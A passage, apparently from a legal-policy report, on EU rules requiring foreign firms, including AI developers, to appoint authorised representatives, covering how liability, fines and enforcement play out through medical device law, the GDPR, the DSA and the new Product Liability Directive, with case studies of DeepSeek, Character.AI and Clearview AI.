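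Authorities can go further and order a representative to act. An authority that finds an unacceptable risk must require the manufacturer, the representative and other relevant businesses to take corrective action, which can include a withdrawal or recall, according to *Authorised Representatives* (2024), a guide from SNITEM, the French device industry's trade association. But SNITEM also says a representative may not modify a product on its own initiative to make it comply.

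### Liability or inspection

The Dutch and Swiss results do not show whether liability makes representatives check. Many representatives fell short despite being jointly liable, but neither regulator published a comparable inspection from before the new rules, and representatives may have been far worse under the directives. IGJ began supervising them because the new regulations had come into force, so liability, compliance officers and inspections all arrived at about the same time. If checking did improve, nobody can tell which of the three was responsible.

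The results also cannot be compared with those for toys. The 2023 check of online offers started from products, while Dutch and Swiss inspectors started from a register of representatives, so their figures could not include manufacturers that had never appointed one. Medical devices probably have more genuine representatives, because hospitals and importers ask for the paperwork, but these inspections do not measure that.

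The timing of the Dutch corrections is more informative, and suggests that inspection is a stronger incentive than liability for routine failings such as an unsigned mandate. By November 2022, joint liability had been in force for most devices for 18 months, yet the nine firms still had faults. Some fixed them as soon as an inspector pointed them out. Once an inspector arrives, a firm faces certain and immediate scrutiny, while a liability claim requires a defective device, an injury, a breach by the manufacturer and a patient who thinks of suing the representative. Liability might matter more for high-risk devices such as heart valves than for plasters, but neither country reports its results by risk.

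The number of lawsuits would be a poor measure of whether liability makes representatives check. A lack of judgments under Article 11(5) could mean that representatives check well and prevent injuries. It could equally mean that patients sue the hospital or the importer instead, that insurers settle privately, or that uncertainty about causation deters lawyers. There are also fewer possible cases than there appear to be. Legacy devices made up 57% of Swissmedic's 2025 sample, and in the EU, MDCG does not include Article 11(5) among the new rules it lists for representatives of such devices. A single judgment against a representative could change behaviour more than the provision has so far, because it would give insurers and their clients a first figure for what liability can cost.

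### The proposal to delete Article 11(5)

The EU may drop the joint liability rule before anyone has properly tested it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December to simplify device law, would delete Article 11(5), which contains the rule. It would also delete Article 11(4), which forbids manufacturers to delegate their core duties to the representative. All the mandates in the Dutch inspections complied with that ban.

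The proposal gives no specific reason for deleting them, only a general statement in its preamble that provisions which merely repeat other requirements or laws should go. That reason is partly convincing for joint liability. The 1985 Product Liability Directive did not make representatives liable as such, so Article 11(5) added a liability they did not already have. The new directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, does make them liable, so a device-specific rule becomes less necessary.

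Other deletions are harder to explain as tidying up. The European Commission would remove manufacturers' duty to have sufficient financial cover for claims, in proportion to their size and the device's risk. It would also remove a rule under which authorities, on request, help injured patients obtain a manufacturer's documents. Patients often need these documents to prove that the manufacturer broke the rules.

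Representatives would still need a compliance officer, but the officer would need only "the requisite expertise" instead of specific degrees or years of experience. Dropping the formal criteria may matter little, since all 24 Dutch representatives met them and some of their officers still struggled with the work. Inspectors could use the vaguer wording to ask whether an officer can do the job, but a firm could also use it to appoint somebody cheaper.

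The proposal would keep the rest of the system, including the sole representative, the duty to end the mandate and the importer's checks in Article 13. The European Commission expects the whole package to save more than €3 billion a year and considered an impact assessment unnecessary. Parliament and the Council have an equal say in the decision (European Parliament, 2025), and either could insist on keeping the liability rule. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, written because the changes would apply in Northern Ireland, gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected date of adoption.

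The same proposal would have taken AI-enabled medical devices out of most of the AI Act. Parliament and the Council rejected that change in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The Canadian maker of a high-risk diagnostic program will therefore have to follow both laws' rules on representatives from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission uses its new power to limit the overlap. If Article 11(5) has been deleted by then, neither law will itself make the representative share the manufacturer's liability, and an injured patient will have to rely on general product liability law.

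## Who can be fined or sued when the developer is out of reach

EU laws that require foreign companies to appoint a representative treat public fines separately from compensation for victims. Most entries in the last column of the table below depend on the new Product Liability Directive.

| Representative for | Must answer authorities | Can be fined | Must compensate victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys, chairs and other goods | Yes | Yes, for breaching its own duties | Yes, under the new directive |
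| Medical devices | Yes | Yes, for breaching its own duties | Yes, already under device law |
| Data protection (GDPR, Article 27) | Yes | Only for its own few duties | No |
| Online intermediaries (Digital Services Act, Article 13) | Yes | Yes in principle, even for its client's breaches | Unsettled |
| High-risk AI systems (AI Act, Article 22) | Yes | Yes, for breaching its own duties | Yes, under the new directive |
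| General-purpose AI models (AI Act, Article 54) | Yes | Not under the Act itself | Probably, under the new directive |

### The data protection representative

Article 27 of the GDPR requires companies outside the EU to appoint a representative in writing if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Companies that use personal data only occasionally and with little risk are exempt. Authorities and individuals can contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data.

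Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the representative is also liable for the controller's breaches. The dispute was over how to read Recital 80 in the GDPR's preamble, which states that appointing a representative "does not affect the responsibility or liability of the controller", but that the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the controller does not comply. The barristers' chambers 5 Essex quotes the recital in *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers*.

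In 2018, draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, suggested that authorities could fine a representative just as they could fine the controller. Some representatives responded by trying to negotiate large indemnities from their clients, according to Mishcon de Reya's *No direct liability for EU representatives under GDPR says EDPB*. The EDPB reversed its position in the final *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), which state that the GDPR "does not establish a substitutive liability of the representative". An authority can start proceedings against the controller by sending the papers to the representative, but the representative is liable only for its own duties. Bird & Bird's *EDPB Publishes Finalised Guidelines on Territorial Scope* identifies these as the duties in Articles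 30 and 58(1) to keep a record of how its client uses personal data and to give the authority information.

An English court reached the same conclusion in 2021. World Compliance Inc, an American company, ran a database of profiles of individuals, including Baldo Sansó Rondón. He sued the company's Article 27 representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, for erasure of his data and compensation. Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim because it had no basis in law (the Law Gazette's *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd*, 2021). She reasoned that if the GDPR's drafters had meant to make representatives liable, they would have stated it clearly in the operative articles rather than relying on one sentence in the preamble (Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*).

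The judge described the representative's job as "a considerably fuller role than a mere postbox", according to *England and Wales High Court rules that the GDPR Art. 27 Representative* by EDPO, a company that sells representative services. But the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that she also raised a practical objection, that a representative standing in for the controller would need to be able to provide what a court ordered. This objection is strong for erasure, since LexisNexis would have had to delete a profile from somebody else's database. It is much weaker for compensation, because a representative with enough money could pay it.

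The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, though it matches the EDPB's view. Suppose a foreign chatbot company leaks a Greek user's conversations about her health. Its representative in Athens must deal with letters from her and the data protection authority, but Article 82 of the GDPR gives her a claim only against a controller or a processor (a company that handles data for a controller). She has to sue the company abroad, or win in Greece and then collect the money abroad.

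### The legal representative under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is stricter than the AI Act. It covers companies that carry or store other people's content or help users find it, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Under Article 13, a provider without an establishment in the Union must appoint a legal representative in a member state where it offers its services. It must give the representative the powers and resources to cooperate with authorities and comply with their decisions. The AI Act has no equally explicit rule about resources.

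Article 13(3) also allows the representative to be held liable for failures to comply with the DSA, without reducing the provider's own liability. A similar provision in the GDPR would probably have saved Rondón's claim from being struck out. The practical effect of Article 13(3) depends on national law, because the Commission's main power to fine very large platforms refers to the provider, not its representative. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation from providers, but it is even less clear whether Article 13(3) extends that claim to the representative, and the courts will have to decide.

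The DSA also gives companies a reason to appoint a representative. A provider with a representative in Ireland deals mainly with the Irish regulator, while one without a representative can face enforcement by any member state. The GDPR offers no such incentive, since a company whose only presence in the Union is a representative still answers to each national authority separately.

### Whom an injured person can sue under the new directive

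The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. "Product" now expressly includes software, and the directive's preamble adds that it makes no difference whether people install the software or use it through the cloud. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

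Article 8 sets out who is liable:

1. The manufacturer is always liable, wherever it is based. If a defective component made the product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable too.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, its importer and its authorised representative are also liable. The victim can sue either without trying the other first.
3. A fulfilment service provider is liable only if the Union has neither an importer nor a representative for the product.
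4. A distributor is liable if the victim cannot identify any of these businesses in the Union and the distributor fails, within a month of being asked, to name one or to name its own supplier.
5. An online marketplace is liable on the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product.

As under device law, businesses liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable.

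Because of the third step, a representative with little money can leave victims worse off than no representative at all. Suppose the Shenzhen doll brand ships from a warehouse in Liège whose owner has €10 million. If the brand has no importer or representative, an injured child's parents can sue the warehouse company. If it appoints a one-person firm in Dublin with €5,000 in the bank, they can sue that firm but not the warehouse company. The marketplace can also avoid liability by replying with the Dublin firm's name within the month.

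The directive is harsher on representatives than device law is. The medical device authorities read their own rule as making a representative liable only if the manufacturer has also breached its regulatory duties. The directive has no such condition, and Article 15 prevents the representative from limiting its liability to victims by contract. A defendant can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but Article 11(2) removes this defence for software, updates and missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A compliance firm in Tallinn that represents the Canadian maker of a diagnostic program could therefore owe damages for a defective update that the maker released after the firm had checked the file.

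The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Someone injured by an AI system that breaches the AI Act may be able to use the safety-rule presumption. The disclosure presumption is less useful against a representative, because a defendant has to disclose only what is "at the defendant's disposal", and the relevant logs may be on a server in Canada. The patient would therefore do better to sue the developer as well. If the developer ignores an order to disclose evidence, the court presumes the defect, though the patient would still have to collect the money.

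General-purpose models probably fall under these rules too. Suppose a Berlin company builds a home-nursing app on an American model, and the app tells a patient to take a double dose. The Berlin company is liable as the app's manufacturer. If the model caused the defect, its American developer is also liable, as the manufacturer of a component, and so is the developer's Article 54 representative. The developer's lawyers might argue that model weights are information, which the preamble excludes from the definition of "product". I doubt this argument would succeed for a model that runs as part of an app, but no court has decided the point.

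The directive might even cover a foreign app maker's data protection representative, which also has a written mandate for specified tasks. The representative would argue that it acts for the app maker in the app maker's role as a data controller, not as a manufacturer. The preamble's examples support this argument because they come from product safety law.

### Does software delivered online have an importer?

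A model never has an importer under the AI Act, but it can have one under the directive, which covers importers of any foreign product, including software. The Munich company that resells the Canadian diagnostic program is an importer under both laws.

Most online software reaches users without a business like the Munich company. When a Spaniard subscribes to a chatbot on a San Francisco laboratory's website, the laboratory itself makes the first supply. A cloud company that stores the program does not obviously count as a fulfilment service provider either, since courts would have to read a definition written for warehouses very broadly to cover computing. If the laboratory has a Dublin subsidiary that sells the subscriptions to Europeans, the subsidiary may be the importer, or the manufacturer if it puts its own name on the service. Otherwise the representative is likely to be the only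 business in the Union that an injured user can sue under the first three steps.

But the directive makes a representative liable only if some other law required the appointment, and it doesn't require anyone to appoint one. If a foreign company ignores the AI Act's duty to appoint a representative, the victim has nobody local to sue unless an app store qualifies as a distributor or falls under the marketplace rule.

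### The harms it covers, and free software

Under the directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

Much of the harm people expect from AI falls outside this list. The preamble excludes pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination, although people can still claim for these under other laws. So an applicant whom the Toronto hiring tool unfairly rejects cannot claim compensation under the directive, and neither can someone whose AI agent makes a bad payment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan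 leaves customers to bear its agent's losses.

If criminals use a defective model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital cannot claim for its lost data, but a patient injured by the shutdown might be able to claim. Under Article 13, the criminals' role does not reduce the developer's liability. The patient would still have to show that the model lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, which could be the hardest part of the case.

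The directive also doesn't cover a model that has never been placed on the EU market or put into service there. If a model being tested in San Francisco breaks into a European company's systems, no representative is liable under these rules, and the laboratory testing it may not be either. This gap is now a political issue. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Green and Socialist members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026. The Commission proposed such a law in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act can lead to fines for the developer, but it doesn't compensate the company whose systems were broken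 into.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Unlike the AI Act's exemption, this one does not depend on how capable the model is. A university that gave away a very powerful model for pure research could need an AI Act representative and still owe victims nothing under the directive. The Hangzhou laboratory has a weaker claim to the exemption because it also sells access to the model it gives away. The preamble also treats software as commercial if the supplier provides it in exchange for personal data and uses that data for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability.

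Anyone who builds free software into a commercial product becomes liable for defects in that software. For example, a French company that makes a customer-service tool from downloaded weights is liable for defects in the weights as well as in its own code. If the weights were originally released non-commercially, the company cannot redirect victims' claims to the people who trained the model.

### Which countries are ready

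A directive, unlike the AI Act, needs a national law in each member state. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass these laws, and the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from that day. Older products stay under the old law, but a substantial update can turn old software into a new product, so a chatbot launched in November 2026 could soon come under the directive.

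Hungary was the first country to write the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law, in December 2025. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no significant progress in 13 of the 27 member states, including France, Spain and Poland. Croatia adopted its law that month. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria had only a ministry's draft. Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November, but it would apply retroactively to products placed on the market from the deadline onwards, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

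Delay in implementing the directive matters more to victims than to regulators, because a person generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. An Austrian injured by foreign software before Austria implements it may have to rely on the old law, which does not make representatives liable simply for being representatives, or sue the Austrian state for being late.

The national laws will also differ in places. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for one presumption, under which a claimant must face difficulties in proving a technically complex case, but the difficulties need not be "excessive". A claimant with a choice of courts might therefore prefer to sue in Finland rather than Germany.

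### A €200 million judgment against a small firm

Winning a case against a representative is worth little if the representative cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell argued that a party treats any harm it causes beyond the value of its assets as if the harm were only as large as those assets. It therefore takes too little care and has too little reason to buy insurance.

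Suppose a foreign AI system injures 1,000 people, and a court orders the developer's representative to pay them €200,000 each, or €200 million in total. The representative has €100,000 of capital and a €5 million insurance policy. If the insurer pays the full €5 million and there are no other creditors, the victims share €5.1 million. Each receives €5,100, about 2.6% of the award.

The effect on the firm's behaviour before the accident is just as large. Say a serious yearly check of the developer's safety work would cut the chance of this accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an average of €1 million of harm a year:

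| Who decides whether to pay for the check | Most it can lose | Average yearly saving from the check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who bears the whole loss | €200 million | €1 million |
| The insurer | €5 million | €25,000 |
| The representative's owners | €100,000 | €500 |

The owners would spend no more than €500 to prevent this accident, even if the award doubled to €400 million. They also risk losing their future income from the business, but for a small compliance firm that is unlikely to raise the figure enough. A fault-based rule would give them slightly more reason to check. If being careful freed the firm from liability, the check would remove the whole 1% risk of being held liable and save the owners €1,000 on average.

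This example is generous in assuming that the firm has insurance, because the directive does not require representatives to carry it. A €200 million claim would bankrupt the firm with or without a €5 million policy, though it might buy the policy to cover smaller claims.

A representative can ask the developer for an indemnity, as some data protection representatives did when they thought they might be liable. This helps victims only if the indemnity covers everything the representative owes. A liquidator can then claim the €200 million from the developer for the benefit of the representative's creditors. An arbitration clause would make that claim easier to enforce, because the United States and China have both joined the 1958 New York Convention on recognising foreign arbitration awards. A developer with good lawyers will ask for a narrower indemnity that reimburses only what the representative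 has paid, which is worth very little when the representative has nothing to pay with.

### Collecting from a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou

The developer remains liable for the whole award, so the victims can pursue the company for the other €194.9 million. If it has no assets in Europe, they need a foreign court to enforce the award.

**In the United States,** a European fine, including one under the AI Act, is generally uncollectable. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties and taxes, and California, like many other states, excludes fines from its law on recognising foreign money judgments. Damages are much easier to collect, because a Californian court will normally enforce a foreign award unless, for example, the European court had no proper jurisdiction over the developer, the procedure was unfair or the result offends local public policy. Defamation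 awards are harder to enforce because a federal law of 2010 blocks foreign judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech. This could matter to someone a chatbot has falsely called a criminal.

Chinese courts have no ordinary procedure for collecting a European regulator's fine. They enforce a foreign damages judgment only if China has a treaty with the country concerned or there is proof of reciprocity, meaning broadly that each country's courts would recognise the other's judgments. France, Italy and Spain have such treaties, while Germany and the Netherlands do not. The Supreme People's Court has relaxed the reciprocity test since 2022, but a court can still refuse enforcement on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest. It might do so if the judgment were large and against a leading Chinese AI laboratory.

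Victims who sue must also serve the court papers properly. The AI Act lets authorities write to the representative, but this rule doesn't cover private claimants. A person suing the Hangzhou laboratory may therefore have to serve the papers through official channels in China, unless the mandate allows the representative to accept them.

### What assets in Europe change

A developer with assets in the Union loses most of these defences. A Commission fine is enforceable in every member state under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and a damages judgment from a Dutch court is enforceable in Ireland without a fresh trial. Creditors can pursue the developer's bank accounts, servers and trademarks, and European customers who owe the developer money can be ordered to pay the creditor instead. A creditor in the EU may also be able to freeze the developer's European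 bank account before the case ends, so that the developer cannot move the money out.

A subsidiary's property is hard to reach through its parent because the subsidiary owns it. Victims with a judgment against the San Francisco parent can seize the parent's shares in its Dublin company, but they can take money from the Dublin company's bank account only if that company is itself liable.

How much victims can recover from the representative depends on whom the laboratory appoints. If it appoints its Dublin subsidiary, the Product Liability Directive makes the subsidiary liable for the laboratory's defective software, which puts all the subsidiary's assets at risk. If it hires the Tallinn firm, victims can sue a representative with €100,000. The subsidiary then stays out of the case as long as it is not also the importer or manufacturer, for example because Europeans buy their subscriptions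 directly from San Francisco. A laboratory that wants to protect its European assets therefore has a reason to appoint the representative with the fewest assets.

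## How foreign AI companies responded when told to appoint a representative

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in Europe without an office, a subsidiary or a representative there. Within a month of its R1 model becoming famous in January 2025, authorities in 13 EU countries had questioned the company, announced inquiries, warned the public or received complaints. Several objected specifically to the lack of a representative. The company eventually appointed one, which allows a before-and-after comparison that the surveys of toys and medical devices do not.

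### Italy gets a reply in one day

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, first wrote to DeepSeek's Hangzhou and Beijing companies on 28 January 2025. It asked which personal data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked whether they trained their models on personal data scraped from the web.

The companies replied the next day. According to the order that followed, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

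The Garante confirmed that the app had gone from the stores but found that the website still worked and existing users could still log in. On 30 January it banned both companies from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It found that they had breached seven articles of the GDPR, including Article 27 by not appointing a representative. It also objected to the English-only privacy policy, the storage of data in China and the companies' failure to answer its main questions.

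The Garante got an answer within a day from DeepSeek, which had no address in Europe. This suggests that finding offshore developers is not the main problem. The problem in this exchange was the legal position DeepSeek took in its answer. A representative in Vienna could have forwarded the Garante's letter and would probably have sent back the same reply, though a good one might have warned DeepSeek beforehand that its position was hopeless. Christakis and Raj report that every data protection authority that considered DeepSeek's argument rejected it.

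The ban also depended on DeepSeek to carry it out. The order binds the two companies from the moment they receive it, and it does not require Italian internet providers to block the website. Ignoring the order is a criminal offence in Italy and can lead to a GDPR fine, but the Garante would have to enforce either penalty against a company in China.

### Greece orders an appointment

Other authorities focused on DeepSeek's missing representative. Eight German state authorities began a coordinated review on 14 February. Heise's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek* attributes the involvement of so many authorities to the lack of an EU representative.

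DeepSeek appointed an EU representative after the Greek data protection authority ordered it to. The authority opened its investigation on 6 February, and on 21 May it issued Interim Ruling 18/2025, which found that the GDPR applied to DeepSeek and ordered the company to designate a representative. On 28 May DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep GmbH, a Vienna firm. The authority closed its investigation the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority closed investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application*.

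DeepSeek appointed a representative within a week of being ordered to, but the authority had taken 104 days to issue the order. The appointment came 118 days after the Italian finding that DeepSeek was breaking Article 27. A representative is supposed to be in place before the first European user signs up. During those months, anyone who wanted DeepSeek to delete their data had nobody in the Union to write to.

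Christakis and Raj are inconsistent about whether DeepSeek had named a contact earlier. In one passage they write that the privacy policy of 14 February 2025 identified an EU representative, but in another they attribute the entry for Prighter to the version of 22 December 2025. The later date fits the other evidence much better. The Greek authority would have had little reason to order an appointment in May if DeepSeek had already made one, and DeepSeek responded to the order by reporting a new appointment rather than pointing to an existing one. Even if the February policy did list an address, that would not by itself satisfy Article 27, which requires a written mandate.

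The closure raises a more serious doubt. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's announcement, *Hellenic DPA investigation of AI application and spyware*, described an investigation into whether the app was lawful under the GDPR, which would cover far more than the representative. Christakis and Raj describe the investigation that ended on 29 May as focused on the representative, so the authority may have narrowed it or kept other questions open. If it did neither, DeepSeek ended a broad investigation by hiring a firm as its representative, without changing how it handled anyone's data.

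### What changed after the appointment

On 6 May of the same month, Berlin's data protection commissioner made a much harder request, asking DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these.

On 27 June, 30 days after Prighter's appointment, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Her press release states that DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU and had not convincingly shown that German users' data was properly protected in China. It does not mention the representative. She had evidently exchanged letters with the company, and its new representative in Vienna did not help her get it to comply.

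Apple and Google had far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek, so the commissioner was in effect trying the method that consumer organisations recommend for online marketplaces. But Christakis and Raj report that neither company removed the app, and Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) reports that Google refused outright.

Pressure on app stores could still work despite this failure. The commissioner used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must review the notice and decide whether to remove the content. By contrast, when Ireland's consumer authority sent marketplaces formal orders about unsafe or badly labelled products in 2025, they removed every listing.

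Apple and Google also had a reasonable legal basis for hesitating. The commissioner relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data to other countries. Christakis and Raj point out that, under the EDPB's guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from European users is not making a "transfer". The GDPR's other rules, including those on security and transparency, would still apply, but an app store's lawyers could fairly conclude that the notice cited the wrong rule.

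DeepSeek's replies make more sense when set beside what each authority wanted:

| Authority | What it asked for | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy (data protection), January 2025 | Answers about its use of personal data | Replied within a day that EU law did not apply |
| South Korea, February 2025 | A pause in new downloads | Withdrew the app from Korean stores |
| Berlin, 6 May 2025 | Removal of the app, or an end to unlawful data flows to China | Did not comply |
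| Greece, 21 May 2025 | A representative in the EU | Appointed one within a week |
| Italy (competition and consumers), by April 2026 | Better warnings about false answers | Gave binding commitments |

The Berlin and Greek demands are the most useful pair to compare, because they reached the same company within 15 days of each other. DeepSeek complied with the Greek demand, which was easier to meet, and refused Berlin's. A sceptic would predict this, since a company can satisfy the duty to appoint a representative by signing a contract. However, Greece issued an order and Berlin made a request, so DeepSeek might have ignored a Greek request too.

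Prighter's appointment helped users somewhat. DeepSeek's December 2025 privacy policy names Prighter as the contact for data requests and lists users' rights and the legal basis for each use of their data. But some of those improvements date from February, before DeepSeek had a representative. The policy still gave Europeans no clear way to keep their conversations out of the company's training data, and the Italian ban was still in force in January 2026.

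DeepSeek was more accommodating towards another Italian regulator, the competition and consumer authority AGCM, which had investigated DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and a service called Nova AI over how they warned users that chatbots make things up. AGCM closed all three cases after accepting binding commitments, as Creative Collaboration's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* (2026) reported on 30 April. DeepSeek made these commitments about its treatment of Italian users even though it had told Italy in January 2025 that it was not in the Italian market.

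It is hard to credit Prighter with this, because an Article 27 representative handles data protection, not consumer law. The commitments also took little work, since a chatbot company can add a warning in an afternoon. Mistral, which is based in Paris and has substantial assets there that could be seized, settled in the same way as DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the Union, so the developer's location may not matter much when the demand is small enough.

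### South Korea gets more

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) had no local contact at DeepSeek either, so it emailed its questions on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after the chatbot's Korean launch. On 15 February DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean app stores. Christakis and Raj describe this as a voluntary step that the regulator had recommended, whereas Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* records an order of 17 February. In either case, people who already had the app could keep using it, so DeepSeek stood to lose new users but not existing ones while it negotiated.

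The company named a Korean representative that same month, three months before it named one in Europe. It then changed the service itself:

- On 17 March it gave users a way to exclude their prompts from training.
- On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean, with the details that Korean law requires.
- On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company in the ByteDance group.
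- During the inspection it introduced age checks and repaired security weaknesses that investigators had found.

The PIPC had discovered that DeepSeek was passing on users' full prompts. DeepSeek said it did this to improve security and the user interface, but the commission considered it unnecessary. On 24 April the commission published its findings and told the company to delete what it had already sent, have a proper legal basis for any further transfers abroad and establish a legal presence in the country. DeepSeek accepted, and downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped.

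DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, which made them binding. It had to report on its compliance within 60 days, and the PIPC planned to inspect it at least twice a year. Korean users thus got an opt-out, age checks and continuing supervision of the company, while European users got a representative, Prighter, and a longer privacy policy.

The Korean representative may well have helped with the translation, the paperwork and the meetings. But having a representative cannot be the main reason for the difference, because DeepSeek later had one in Europe too, and European regulators still did not get what the PIPC had got.

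### Why the same company behaved differently

One explanation from Christakis and Raj, fear of the PIPC's severe orders, is only partly convincing, because the Garante also had a reputation for severity. It had banned ChatGPT in 2023, and in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's launch, it fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI appealed. If such a reputation were enough, DeepSeek should have sent Italy a more careful letter. The PIPC had ordered a model destroyed in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, which is arguably a worse penalty than a fine that nobody can collect. But it would have had just as much trouble as the Garante in destroying a model on a server in China.

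The rule that foreign companies with a Korean unit must name it as their representative explains even less. It became law in April 2025 but took effect only in October, months after DeepSeek had agreed to comply. DeepSeek also seems to have had no Korean unit, since the PIPC told it in April to establish a presence.

Christakis and Raj favour the explanation that DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea but not in Italy because it valued the South Korean market more. This is plausible, but so far it is close to circular, because the best evidence that DeepSeek valued South Korea more is that it cooperated there. They cite Microsoft research that puts DeepSeek's share of chatbot use at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. Those figures suggest that the company could do without South Korea as easily as it could do without Western Europe.

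The two regulators also handled the company differently, which may matter as much as fear or money. The Garante banned DeepSeek two days after its first question, in an order that lists breaches but sets out no steps for lifting the ban. The PIPC paused new downloads, inspected the service for two months and told the company exactly what to fix. A small firm contacted by a dozen regulators might sensibly respond first to the one that explained how to restore its service.

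European regulators were also asking for something more difficult than adding an opt-out or blocking one flow of data to one company, which a few engineers could do. Much of their objection concerned the storage of data in China and the Chinese authorities' access to it, and DeepSeek could probably meet that objection only by running a separate service outside the country.

OpenAI's experience is partial evidence against the idea that a sudden ban discourages cooperation. Italy's Garante banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and gave OpenAI 20 days to respond. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU but already had a representative there. It improved its privacy notices, let users opt out of training and restored the service in Italy within weeks. The representative might have made that easier, but OpenAI also had Microsoft's funding and wanted to sell to Europeans, and either would explain the result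 without the representative.

Separating these explanations would take several developers facing the same demand from the same regulator, some with a representative and some without.

### The price of appointing one late

On 3 July 2026 the Garante fined another American chatbot company, Character Technologies, €158,000 and ordered it to correct its practices. The company runs Character.AI, a service on which users, including children, create and chat with fictional characters. It had been slow to appoint a representative, and Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* lists Article 27 among the eight GDPR articles the company breached.

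According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the company was late in naming its EU representative and in assessing the risks to users' data. The authority also found fault with its privacy information, protection of minors and age checks.

A developer that appoints a representative late can still be fined for the months without one. The Garante's fine was small, and most of it was presumably for the other failings. If the Garante had divided it equally among the eight articles breached, the missing representative would have cost just under €20,000. Hiring a representative from the start is probably cheaper than that for a small company, but the difference would not matter to a large one.

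### Clearview AI and the fines nobody collects

Clearview AI, a New York company, has never agreed to appoint a representative. It copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells a tool, mainly to American police forces, that matches new photographs against them. It has no base in the EU and says it has no customers there.

European authorities decided that the GDPR applied to Clearview anyway, because it was monitoring people in Europe. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the order to stop, and the Netherlands announced a fine of €30.5 million in September 2024. The fines total €95.7 million. Italy and Greece also faulted Clearview for having no representative, and Italy ordered it to appoint one.

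Clearview treated the decisions as having no force. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch one unlawful and unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained that European authorities had still found no way to enforce their fines and bans against the company.

If Clearview really has no European sales or property, regulators there have nothing to block or seize. Hiring a representative firm like Prighter would only have given regulators an address for the fines, and they already had one.

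Authorities and campaigners have therefore started to look at the people who run the company. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable for the violations. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The threat is limited to managers who travel to Europe or own assets there, but managers may have personal reasons to visit even if the company has no presence in Europe.

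Britain, by contrast, spent years litigating whether its law applied at all. Its regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, a tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, and a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025 and sent the case back. Even if the regulator wins completely, it would have what France had in 2022, a valid fine against a company in New York.

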